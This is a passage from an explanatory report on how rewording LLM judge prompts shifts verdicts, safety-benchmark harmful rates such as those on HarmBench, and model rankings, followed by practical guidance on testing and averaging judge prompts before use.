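| Grave but unlikely harm | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 (UNSAFE) | 0.41 (SAFE) |
| Minor but likely harm | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 (SAFE) | 0.65 (UNSAFE) |

If a new phrase draws more attention to likelihood, the texts swap places and both verdicts flip. Moving a single cut-off could not cause both flips.

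Researchers could use item response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school tests, to separate these effects in LLM judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to judges whose prompts contain typing errors, extra line breaks or substituted synonyms. According to *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), the first paper's model gives each version of the prompt its own parameters. In models of this type, these parameters describe how sharply the scores separate texts and where the cut-offs between scores lie.

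### Predicting which verdicts are unstable

A user of a judge would like to know which verdicts to distrust. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate this for single items judged by a panel of models. They start from the probability that each judge gives to each of two answers, converted to log-odds (the logarithm of one probability divided by the other):

log-odds = *aq* + *b* + *δ* + *κ* + noise

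Here *q* is the panel's shared preference on the item, *a* is how strongly a judge follows that preference, and *b* is the judge's general leaning. Changing the prompt adds a shift *δ* common to all judges and a shift *κ* specific to each judge.

Since *δ* and *κ* are the same for every item, this is a version of the cut-off model. A shift of 0.5 raises a probability of 50% to 62%, but one of 95% only to 97%. The items most likely to flip are therefore those whose probability was already near 50%.

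Five open models judged every pair of answers in the benchmarks LLMBar (419 items) and LLMEval² (200 items) in both orders and under three rubrics, giving 30 verdicts per item. The standard rubric asked for the better or correct answer. The strict one added that an answer with any material error should lose, and the third told the judge to check facts and compliance with the instructions before choosing. The rubrics are not equivalent, because an answer with one material error could still be the better of the two under the standard rubric.

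Ba and colleagues combine three warning signs into a risk score: an undecided panel, a judge whose confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict, and sensitivity to changes in the prompt. On LLMBar, the panel's majority verdict was wrong on 37.1% of all test items, but on 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. On LLMEval², the figures were 21.0% and 16.0%.

The risk score's advantage over simpler measures is uncertain on these benchmarks. On LLMBar, the chance that a wrong verdict scored higher than a correct one was 0.654 for the risk score and 0.640 for the best simple measure of disagreement. On LLMEval², the figures were 0.632 and 0.603. A random score would give 0.5. The test sets had only 83 and 40 items, and results varied across random splits by more than these differences.

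These results concern wrong verdicts, and Ba and colleagues don't test whether the score predicts which verdicts flip when the rubric changes. Their sensitivity measure estimates how far the average shifts would move a text in that position, rather than counting flips on the text itself, so it can't detect a text that reacts unusually to a particular phrase. It can still give reason to doubt a unanimous panel. In one case from another benchmark, Chatbot Arena, all judges chose the same answer and the sensitivity measure was at its maximum, but the human preference was for the other answer. The only change to the prompt in that benchmark was the order of the answers.

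*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tests which verdicts change when a judge is challenged in conversation. Nine judges each gave a verdict, and the next message disputed it, for example by claiming that three reviewers disagreed. The size of the panel's original majority best predicted which verdicts would change, with an average rank correlation of magnitude 0.59, followed by consistency across repeated runs, at 0.42. The study left out paraphrased prompts because small wording changes can alter a policy's meaning, so it's unknown whether the majority's size would predict flips under rewording equally well. The small overlap between judges in the experiment by Weng and colleagues suggests that it might not.

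Knowing which texts are difficult probably won't be enough to predict which verdicts flip. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) analyzed flips on 972 items after researchers added misleading cues, such as an appeal to authority, or changed the order of the answers. Lasting differences between items accounted for only about 17% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. The type of cue mattered a great deal, and the type of rewording may too.

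### When more than one verdict is defensible

Some rubrics don't determine a single answer, so an unstable verdict isn't always a fault in the judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call a rating task indeterminate when several ratings can be correct, because the text or the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle.

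A forced choice allows one answer, such as yes or no, while a response set lets the rater select every reasonable answer. If two judges both consider yes and no reasonable for a text, but one picks yes and the other picks no, a forced choice records a disagreement even though both would select the same answers in a response set.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges resolve such cases very differently. They estimated how often a judge that had chosen the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. For summaries rated "not fluent", the estimates ranged from 10% for one judge to 53% for another.

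They did not reword the prompts, but their distinction helps in interpreting flips. Suppose a rubric that forbids "any risk of harm" is applied to the answer about ibuprofen and aspirin from the first section. If the judge considers both verdicts defensible, a trivial change of wording may change its choice. The flip is then due to a gap in the rubric, which doesn't specify whether a small, well-known risk counts. If the rubric's author adds that such risks are acceptable when the answer mentions a pharmacist, and the verdict still flips, the problem is in the judge.

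Borderline records in ASSEBench have labels that differ between a strict and a lenient standard, but each standard may still give a definite verdict. A flip between two equivalent versions of the same policy can therefore be an error even on those records. To find out whether a policy leaves the verdict open, researchers would have to ask people to apply that one policy and mark every verdict it permits.

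### Other possible causes

One possible reason a rewording moves the cut-off is that particular words carry associations from training. The experiments with renamed labels support this for verdict names. Such associations may also be why irrelevant notes push verdicts towards UNSAFE, but Weng and colleagues did not test this, for example by comparing audit stamps with informal notes that are equally irrelevant.

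Another cause is that the verdict tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so a small change in the prompt could reverse their order, as rounding does between identical runs. This would explain flips on texts that people find easy, provided the judge was almost undecided. Researchers could test this by checking whether the probability of a verdict under the original wording predicts a flip under equivalent rewrites. The studies above that use such probabilities instead changed the order of the answers, added cues or altered the standard. The test is also difficult for many current judges, because providers often don't reveal token probabilities and a reasoning model largely settles its verdict before writing it.

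A judge can also misread a rule, as Claude Haiku did with the Korean double negative in Han and Kim's experiment. Such an error is unrelated to strictness and can reverse the verdict even on a clear text. The number of flips caused by misreading is unknown because the main studies of rewording count verdicts but don't classify the judges' reasons.

Larger models may do better, but the evidence is thin, as the results for GPT-5.6-sol and Qwen 3 showed. Newer models aren't always better. Mistral Small 3.2 is the same size as its predecessor, but the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals was 0.24 standard deviations, down from 0.73 for the predecessor. In the same study, the gap was 1.88 for Qwen 3.5 and 3.17 for Qwen 3.6.

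Reasoning seems to help a judge resist pressure, but it may also make its verdicts less stable under trivial changes. In *Jagged Judges*, the three judges with reasoning switched on were the three most resistant to pressure. They came from only two vendors, but Grok 4.1 was tested both ways, and it kept 81% of its verdicts under pressure with reasoning and 65% without. The reasoning version was also the least stable of the nine judges under trivial changes, such as a repeated run or a random string in the prompt, with 9% of its verdicts changing. A long chain of reasoning may give a judge firmer grounds for its verdict and also more opportunities to reach a different one. Neither result shows how reasoning affects flips under a reworded rubric. Testing that would require running the same judge with and without reasoning on equivalent rewrites of a rubric.

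## How far does judge wording move benchmark scores and model rankings?

Verdict flips in opposite directions largely cancel out in a benchmark average, as in the earlier example of 250 factuality verdicts. Flips in one direction shift the average, but they change a ranking only if they affect some models more than others.

Suppose a judge labels 20 of chatbot A's 100 responses harmful and 24 of chatbot B's 100. A stricter wording flips ten of A's verdicts from safe to harmful but only three of B's, because fewer of B's safe responses are close to the judge's cut-off. A's harmful rate rises from 20% to 30% and B's from 24% to 27%, so B now ranks as the safer chatbot.

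One-way shifts can also involve ties. When Yorke's judge gave its verdict without reasoning, the score dropped four points and ties became much more common. The verdict changed to a tie on 31.4% of the questions and switched from one winner to the other on only 4.0%.

### Twelve judge prompts with one definition of harm

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) measured how much the judge prompt shifts scores on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Six models each answered every request once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at temperature 0, then labelled each response harmful or not harmful under each of twelve judge prompts. All twelve prompts defined a response as harmful if it gives specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

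Each prompt told the judge either to check a response claim by claim or to assess it as a whole, and either gave the judge an expert persona or only stated the task. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of these four combinations. The table shows the harmful rate, in percent, for six of the twelve prompts.

| Judge prompt | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
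|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim by claim, persona, wording 1 | 15.3 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Claim by claim, persona, wording 2 | 13.3 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Claim by claim, persona, wording 3 | 33.3 | 21.1 | 18.7 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Whole response, no persona, wording 1 | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Whole response, no persona, wording 2 | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
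| Whole response, no persona, wording 3 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| Highest minus lowest, all 12 prompts | 24.2 | 18.6 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 2.1 | 4.2 |

DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% on the same responses, depending on the judge prompt. Rewording the prompt within a single prompt type changed the rate by up to 20.1 percentage points, while prompt types differed by only 2 or 3 points on average.

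Wording 3 gave the highest rate in all four types for every model except MiniMax. Zhang suggests that its persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", may have made it stricter. But wording 3 was also the strictest in the prompts without a persona, so the persona can't be the whole explanation. The effect is also hard to guess from the text. In the last type, wording 2 produced far fewer harmful verdicts than wording 3, even though it asks the judge to assess "potential harmfulness", which sounds stricter than asking whether responses "contain harmful content", as wording 3 does.

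Zhang ran each prompt only once, so we can't tell how much the results vary between identical runs, but this noise is unlikely to explain the large shifts. Yorke reports that at most 9.7% of verdicts changed between identical runs of the four judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, one of which was Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a tenth of 400 verdicts flipped in random directions, the harmful rate would typically move by √40 ÷ 400, or 1.6 percentage points. The small ranges for GPT-4.1 and MiniMax could be mostly noise, because noise alone would produce a gap between the highest and lowest of twelve results.

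Unreadable answers, which Zhang excluded, can't explain the large shifts either, because they made up only 3.6% to 5.4% of the answers under each prompt. The lack of human labels is a more basic limit, because without them the experiment can't show whether 13.3%, 37.5% or something in between is the right figure for DeepSeek.

### Effects on rankings

Zhang compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order and in opposite orders:

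τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Six models make 15 pairs, so a single swap between neighbours gives 13/15, or 0.87. The mean over all pairs of prompts was 0.89, so two prompts disagreed, on average, about the order of slightly less than one pair of models.

DeepSeek had the highest harmful rate under all twelve prompts, and MiniMax had the lowest, although GPT-4.1 tied with it under one. Only two pairs in the middle of the ranking changed places, and both included Claude Sonnet, which was also the judge. GLM-5 looked safer than Claude Sonnet under two prompts and less safe under nine, and Kimi and Claude Sonnet swapped under one.

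Zhang reports these reversals in 83.6% of samples for GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet, and in 67.9% for Kimi and Claude Sonnet. Zhang redrew the 400 requests at random 1,000 times and counted a reversal whenever any two of the twelve prompts disagreed about the order. The chance that one particular change of prompt reverses a pair is much lower. Under the same any-two-prompts count, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax reversed in 51.5% of the samples, so MiniMax's first place is less secure than Zhang suggests.

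Including models that are easy to rank can also raise tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) compared an LLM judge's ranking of 75 search systems with a human ranking. Leaving out the 15 weakest systems lowered tau from 0.89 to 0.84. In Zhang's experiment, every prompt ranked DeepSeek in the same place, and leaving it out would also lower tau to about 0.84.

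Other evidence on wording and rankings is mixed. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) found that switching between two judge prompts barely changed the rankings of search systems, even though agreement on single items changed by up to 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The paper attributes the change in agreement to a shifted threshold for relevance, which would leave a ranking intact if it affected all systems about equally. Padolsey reports that a ranking of haiku "significantly reshuffled" when only the comparison prompt changed, but gives too little detail to show how large the change was.

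When models have similar scores, their ranking can change even if the judge prompt stays the same. Three identical runs of Yorke's default prompt placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 models, because several neighbours had scores within about two points.

Replacing the judge model may reorder models more than rewording its prompt does. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found a tau of 0.42 to 0.87 between different judges' rankings on Arena-Hard, but 0.87 to 0.96 on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), five judges ranked nine systems, and their tau with the ranking from human votes ran from 0.167 to 0.889. These benchmarks compare different sets of models, so their figures allow only a rough comparison of the two effects.

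Zhang tried to compare the effects directly by dividing the twelve prompts among three judges, which lowered the mean tau to 0.74. GLM-5 had the highest average harmful rate, at 14.2%, against 7.9% for Claude Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax, but it received only the third wordings. Claude Sonnet averaged 17.0% with those same prompts in the main experiment, so GLM-5 was the more lenient of the two.

### Why the shift is larger than for certified policies

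Weng and colleagues tested policy rewrites that annotators had certified as equivalent, and no judge's average excess flip rate exceeded 7.6 points. Much of the difference from Zhang's 24.2 points comes from one category of requests.

| Category | Requests | Average harmful rate | Highest minus lowest rate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 100 | 17.5% | 39.6 |
| Misinformation | 65 | 7.3% | 5.4 |
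| Chemical and biological | 56 | 5.5% | 4.3 |
| Cybercrime | 67 | 15.0% | 3.5 |
| Illegal activity | 65 | 3.4% | 3.1 |
| General harm | 22 | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 25 | 0.0% | 0.0 |

The average harmful rate of the six models varied by about 12 points across prompts. Copyright accounts for about 10 of those points, since it makes up a quarter of the requests and its rate varied by 39.6 points. On the other 300 requests, the average rate can't have moved by more than about 3.5 points, which is close to the results for certified policies. The rate for harassment didn't change, but this is weak evidence of stability because the judge found no harmful responses there under any prompt.

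Zhang suggests that copyright is sensitive because people can disagree about whether, for example, a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful. The definition of harm also fits copyright badly. If a chatbot reproduces a song's lyrics, the copying itself is the harm, and the lyrics are not "actionable information" that enables anything further. A judge has to stretch the definition, and small cues in the prompt may affect how it does so.

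The headline figure is also the gap between the two most extreme of twelve prompts, for the most sensitive of six models. Averaged over the six models, two randomly chosen wordings of the same type gave harmful rates about 6 points apart. This average is a fairer comparison with the results for certified policies, although it could understate the effect of wording, because verdict flips in opposite directions cancel out in a harmful rate.

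Nobody checked that Zhang's prompts were equivalent. Zhang kept the same definition of harm but freely rewrote the instructions around it, and the paper prints only part of each prompt. Some wordings may have set a slightly different standard. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when teams write their own prompts from one definition, but weaker evidence about the effect of synonyms or sentence structure.

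### Scores that look comparable but are not

In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3 had a higher harmful rate than GLM-5 under all twelve prompts. But if one paper reported DeepSeek V3's rate under one prompt (13.3%) and another reported GLM-5's rate under a different prompt (26.6%), a reader would conclude that DeepSeek V3 is twice as safe.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that some studies of attacks on chatbots train their own classifiers, others write custom judge prompts, and some don't specify how they judged the responses. On about 5.3 million responses, two popular judges gave success rates that differed by up to 25% for particular attacks. Those judges were different models, so the gap reflects the whole setup, not the wording alone.

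Judge prompts for LoCoMo, a benchmark of how well AI systems remember long conversations, differ in how strict they are. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) uses a prompt from the developers of the memory system Mem0. The prompt tells the judge to be generous and accept any answer that "touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) requires the judge to reject answers that are too vague or lack essential information.

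*Synthius-Mem* (2026) contains an example on which these prompts could disagree. The question is what setback a woman called Melanie faced in October 2023, and the reference answer is that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery. The system answered that she was in a serious car accident on a family road trip. The paper treats this as correct because both answers describe the same injury. Under the generous prompt, a judge would presumably accept it, but under the stricter one, a judge could reject it for leaving out the pottery. Both verdicts could be right, because the prompts set different standards.

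*Synthius-Mem* also notes that another memory system uses a five-point scale and that a third has not published its judge prompt. *SmartSearch* (2026) deals with the problem by reporting LoCoMo results under two protocols and comparing systems only within each.

Using the same judge prompt for every model removes one source of error but doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why with a formula for the average rate a judge will report:

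measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

In their example, attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60% if the judge's hit and false-alarm rates are 76% and 16% for the first system, and 90% and 30% for the second. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook a distinctive kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this error with other models.

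The wording of a prompt can change the balance between wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers even when the judge's accuracy stays the same. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges check answers to difficult questions, wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Accuracy was about 96.5% on average. At a 3.5% error rate, the minimal prompt would overstate the tested model's score by about 2.2 points and the detailed prompt by about 0.2. Two papers using equally accurate judges could therefore report scores 2 points apart for the same answers.

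### Choosing a favourable wording

If several judge prompts seem reasonable, a researcher can report the one that favours their own system. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each wording moves the gap between their scores at random, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A researcher who tries five wordings and keeps the most favourable will report a lead of 2.3 points on average.

This can happen unintentionally. Researchers may revise the prompt until the results look right, and results that favour their own method are more likely to look right. Vaugrante and Hagendorff write that researchers typically choose judge prompts intuitively. They also cite an analysis of text-generation research which found that fewer than 8% of studies with an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. Without that check, researchers can easily keep a wording that favours their method.

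Direct evidence that benchmark authors select judge prompts to favor a particular model is hard to find, but Zhang's results show that they could. The developer of GLM-5 could choose a prompt that gives GLM-5 a lower harmful rate than Claude Sonnet (15.0% versus 16.8%), and Anthropic could choose one that reverses the order (8.3% for GLM-5 versus 4.8% for Claude Sonnet).

The most extensive evidence on selective choice of models and prompts comes from social science. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published studies, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination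 of model and prompt produced one. Where human labels did show a significant difference, at least one combination reversed its direction for 68.3% of the hypotheses.

Prompt choices accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in the risk of a wrong conclusion in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. Their conclusion that "a handful of prompt paraphrases" is enough to make almost anything look significant therefore overstates the role of wording. A dishonest researcher in the experiment could also choose among 18 models, some very small, and with 90 or more combinations, chance alone would produce many false positives.

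Even without deliberate selection, the largest models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time and the smallest about half the time, on a measure that gives equal weight to false positives and to missed or reversed effects. These figures concern differences between groups of texts, so they don't measure how often a benchmark ranks two models wrongly.

### Effects on training

Judge wording could also affect what a model learns, since verdicts often supply the reward in training, but the evidence is only indirect. The training experiments by Gondara et al. and Zhang et al. changed the judge's scale, answer format or order of reasoning, but didn't isolate the wording of its criteria. Zhang's HarmBench paper cites an earlier study that varied the framing of training examples, rather than a judge's instructions, and found that this changed how often a model refused requests even though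 the underlying principles were the same.

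## How can a judge prompt be tested before it is used, and made steadier?

Suppose a health publisher wants to use the judge from the first section to decide which chatbot answers about medicines reach its readers. The rubric says that an answer "must not expose the user to any risk of harm", and the judge returns ACCEPTABLE or UNACCEPTABLE. Before using the judge, the publisher can find out how much its verdicts depend on the prompt by testing it with a few hundred labelled answers and a few thousand calls.

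### Choosing and labelling the answers

People who know the subject, in this case pharmacists, first label a set of real chatbot answers under the rubric as written. Without their labels, the publisher could count flips but couldn't tell which verdict was wrong. Each pharmacist should mark every verdict the rubric allows. If most of them mark both verdicts for the answer about ibuprofen and aspirin, "any risk" is too vague, and the publisher should define it before attributing the flips to the judge.

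The set needs more borderline answers than a random sample would have, which is why Weng and colleagues took equal numbers of borderline and clear records. The publisher then has to weight the results to match the mix of answers in ordinary use. If a rewording flips the verdict on 8% of borderline answers and 3% of clear ones, the flip rate in a half-and-half sample is 5.5%. It would be 3.5% in ordinary use if one answer in ten were borderline.

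The publisher should not run the final test on the answers it used to improve the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes in tuning prompts. The guidance is about prompts for the model being evaluated, but a judge prompt can also fit too closely to the examples used to improve it. The risk is greater with software such as DSPy, which searches for better prompts automatically.

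### Writing the rewrites

Each rewrite should change one thing, and the publisher should write down the expected effect before running it.

| Change | New prompt | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The answer may not put the user at any risk of harm." | None |
| Labels | Category 1 and Category 2 replace ACCEPTABLE and UNACCEPTABLE | None |
| Order | The labels and the answer format come before the rubric | None |
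| Scale | A score from 1 to 5, with a cut-off chosen on the practice answers | Few flips, if any |
| Looser standard | "... any serious risk of harm." | Some answers become acceptable |
| New exception | "A small risk is acceptable if the answer says when to ask a pharmacist." | Only answers that meet both conditions become acceptable |
| Stricter standard | "The answer must also name the side effects of any combination it allows." | Some answers become unacceptable |

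The aspirin answer should pass under the new exception but fail under the stricter standard, because it doesn't mention stomach bleeding. The pharmacists need to label the whole set again under each changed standard, since a judge could otherwise pass the test by becoming more lenient with every answer.

Three people should compare each equivalent rewrite with the original, using the six-point checklist described earlier. The code that Weng and colleagues released can run without annotators, but its automatic check only confirms that a rewrite has a suitable length, differs from the original and contains the verdict words. The phrase "any serious risk" would pass that check. Writing at least two versions of each equivalent rewrite also helps, because a single version can be an exception, as one deferential prompt was for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

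### Running the test

The judge should run with the settings it will have in use and with caching turned off. The original prompt runs three times on every answer and each rewrite twice. Alternating between prompts, instead of finishing one before starting the next, keeps an unannounced model update from being mistaken for an effect of wording.

With two versions of each equivalent rewrite and one of each changed standard, the test takes 25 calls per answer, or 7,500 calls for 300 answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) ran 50,760 safety judgments for about $12. At that rate the publisher's test would cost less than $2, although long texts or an expensive reasoning model could raise the price many times over. The pharmacists' time will usually cost more than the calls.

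The publisher calculates the excess flip rate for each equivalent rewrite and counts the flips in each direction. When the standard itself changes, the useful figure is the judge's accuracy on the answers whose correct verdict has changed.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a rewording flips 15 of 300 verdicts, a flip rate *f* of 5%. The 95% confidence interval extends on either side by about

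1.96 × √(*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n*) = 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 300) = 0.025

so the true rate probably lies between 2.5% and 7.5%. Subtracting repeat noise makes the result less certain, because the noise is an estimate too. If 9 of the 300 verdicts differ between two identical runs, the noise *r* is 3% and the excess is 2 percentage points. When the flips and the noise fall on unrelated answers, the margin becomes

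1.96 × √((*f*(1 − *f*) + *r*(1 − *r*)) ÷ *n*) = 0.031

The interval for the excess runs from −1.1 to 5.1 points, so this test can't show whether the wording had any effect.

| Answers | Margin for a 5% flip rate | Margin after subtracting 3% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±4.3 points | ±5.4 points |
| 300 | ±2.5 points | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.7 points |
| 3,000 | ±0.8 points | ±1.0 point |

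The margins in the last column shrink if the publisher averages over more repeat runs, or if the same unstable answers cause both the flips and the noise. Resampling whole answers, as described earlier, accounts for that overlap.

Weng and colleagues calculated that they had a better than 85% chance of detecting a 5-point excess with 300 records, and an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point excess with 200. A few hundred answers are therefore enough to reveal a badly unstable prompt, but not to show that a prompt is stable to within a point or two. The publisher would need about 1,500 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point excess in the example.

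If a developer tests five harmless rewrites of a prompt, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23% if the tests are independent. A new exception may also apply to only 30 of the 300 answers, which leaves the judge's accuracy on those 30 uncertain by up to 18 points either way, so the publisher should collect extra answers of that kind.

### Is the shift large enough to matter?

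Bellibatlu and colleagues use a threshold of 2 points and Weng and colleagues use 5, but both are conventions. The publisher can set its own based on what the verdicts will be used to decide.

If the judge filters 10,000 answers a day, an excess of 2 percentage points means that the prompt's phrasing determines whether each of about 200 answers reaches readers. Whether that is tolerable depends on which answers they are, so someone should read the ones that flipped. Blocking a few cautious answers by mistake does less harm than letting one dangerous answer through.

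To find out which of two chatbots is safer, the publisher has to calculate the shift for each and compare the difference between the shifts with the gap between the chatbots' scores. A difference of 2 points could reverse a lead of 1.5 points but not one of 10.

### Keeping the result valid

A test result applies only to the prompt and model version tested. The Judge Card proposed by Weng and colleagues records most of what someone would need to repeat the test. The International Network also wants evaluators to keep the judge's full logs and to note the provider, the version of the evaluation code and the prompt templates. The provider matters because companies can serve the same model differently, for example with less precise arithmetic, which may change its behaviour.

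The publisher should rerun the test on the same answers after every model update. Results can change even without an announced update, as Gemini's did between two rounds of data collection. Padolsey recommends connecting such tests to Promptfoo, a tool that can rerun them automatically.

### Tools that run parts of the test

Several groups have released code, but the tools vary different things.

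| Tool | What it changes | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Reliability Harness | Mainly the judged text | Finding out whether a judge notices real faults and ignores irrelevant features |
| Collective Intelligence Project's suite | Labels, order, score scales and prompt templates | Looking for many kinds of prompt effect quickly |
| JudgeSense | The wording of short instructions | Comparing judge models on a common set of 880 items |
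| Code behind the Judge Card | The wording and strictness of a safety policy | Testing rewordings and changed standards together |

RAND's harness, described in *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), has the most extensive set of tests. It paraphrases an answer, changes its layout or length, or rewrites it so that it clearly breaks the rubric. It can also write new texts for each level of a score scale and alter records of AI agents at work. A person can accept, edit or reject every generated item. Reviewers had to edit 14 of the 16 agent records that a model had altered to break the rubric.

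The published trial used four judges and only about 10 to 16 items per test. If a judge gets 4 of 10 items right, its true accuracy could be between 12% and 74%. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges more than paraphrases do. On student essays, the judges gave the expected score in 35% to 53% of cases after layout changes and in 60% after paraphrasing. But they did so in only 38% of cases when identical essays were repeated, so the layout changes had no clear effect there. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, the judges did worse after paraphrasing (58%) than after layout changes (73% to 83%).

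The harness treats the judge model, prompt and rubric as one configuration. The publisher could therefore run the same generated items under two wordings of its own prompt and compare the verdicts.

JudgeSense comes with its own instructions, so it is more useful for choosing a judge model than for testing the publisher's rubric. But its automatic check of paired wordings is easy to copy. Padolsey's suite covers the widest range of prompt changes, but none of the measures in its description subtracts repeat noise.

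### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance focuses on comparing judges with people. The International Network tells evaluators to validate a judge against human verdicts on a representative sample, check it for bias, and grade all models with the same rubric and the same judge. It lists using several judges or several rubrics as an option. It describes at length how to vary and document the prompts given to the model being evaluated, but its advice on judges does not include rewording the judge prompt to check whether the verdicts change.

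The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is guidance for third-party evaluators and organisations that assess AI models for governments and businesses. It builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on that draft until March 31, 2026 and described adoption as voluntary.

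The UK AI Security Institute holds that evaluators need to establish a judge's reliability for the specific task before they can use it with confidence. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the institute, proposes doing this during the evaluation itself, using a Bayesian regression model to assess the judge alongside the main results. Evaluators could add the version of the judge prompt to such a model as another factor.

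Benchmarks rarely measure the effect of prompt wording. Messing surveyed 13 of them and found none that measured prompt variation separately. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish confidence intervals, but these cover only the variation from the choice of items. The safety benchmark AILuminate uses several judges but doesn't report how much the prompt contributes to the variation in scores.

### Averaging over several wordings

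If no single wording is clearly right, the publisher can run several and average the results. Messing gives a formula for how much this helps. For one judge, leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of a benchmark average is

variance = *I* ÷ *N* + *W* ÷ *V* + *X* ÷ (*NV*) + *E* ÷ (*NVR*)

where *N* is the number of items, *V* the number of wordings and *R* the number of runs. *I* is the variance between items and *W* the variance between wordings. *X* measures how differently the wordings affect different items, and *E* is the repeat noise. More items reduce every term except *W* ÷ *V*, which only more wordings can reduce.

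In this invented example, the judge accepts 70% of answers, so *I* is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Changing the wording shifts the acceptance rate with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The table leaves out the last two terms of the formula because they are small here.

| Answers | Wordings | Standard error from items alone | Standard error including wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.6 points | 4.0 points |
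| 300 | 5 | 2.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 3,000 | 5 | 0.8 points | 1.6 points |

Running five wordings on 300 answers takes 1,500 calls and is about as precise as running one wording on 3,000 answers. A large benchmark with one judge prompt can also be misleading. In the third row, an ordinary confidence interval would be ±1.6 points, but the correct one is ±6.1.

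How much averaging helps depends on how large *W* is. Messing had three judges classify 141 safety items under five wordings and three temperatures. Wording accounted for about 4% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular items accounted for 44%. Using three wordings with three judges cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running everything cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost. But 94% of the verdicts were "safe", which leaves few texts near the cut-off, and the wordings were close paraphrases written by a language model. Messing treats the 4% as a lower bound. *W* can be much larger when teams write their prompts independently, as in Zhang's HarmBench experiment.

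A developer who doesn't know how large *W* is can start with a pilot. Messing recommends at least 30 items, two wordings and three runs of each to identify the largest source of variance, and three wordings with five runs for usable estimates.

Averaging also makes it harder to raise a score by choosing a favourable prompt. In Messing's simulation, someone who tries ten configurations and reports the best one gains 0.26 points on a 5-point scale. With one judge, averaging over eight wordings reduces that gain by only 12%. Three judges with a single wording reduce it by 30%, and three judges with five wordings by 46%.

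A filter needs a verdict on each answer, so the publisher can take a majority vote over five wordings. If each wording independently has a 90% chance of producing UNACCEPTABLE, the majority verdict is UNACCEPTABLE 99% of the time. At 60%, that figure is only 68%, so voting does little for the most borderline answers. A split vote does help identify them, though, and the publisher can send those answers to a pharmacist. In one of Messing's experiments, with 50 texts that nine people had also judged, the verdicts that varied most across judges, wordings and temperatures were much more often wrong (a correlation of −0.68 between variation and accuracy).

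A publisher that doesn't want to average results across wordings can report their range. It should also give the number of wordings, because the range grows as more are tried. If results follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 1.1 standard deviations for two wordings, 2.3 for five and 3.3 for twelve. The publisher can avoid this problem by listing the result for every wording.

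### Errors that every wording shares

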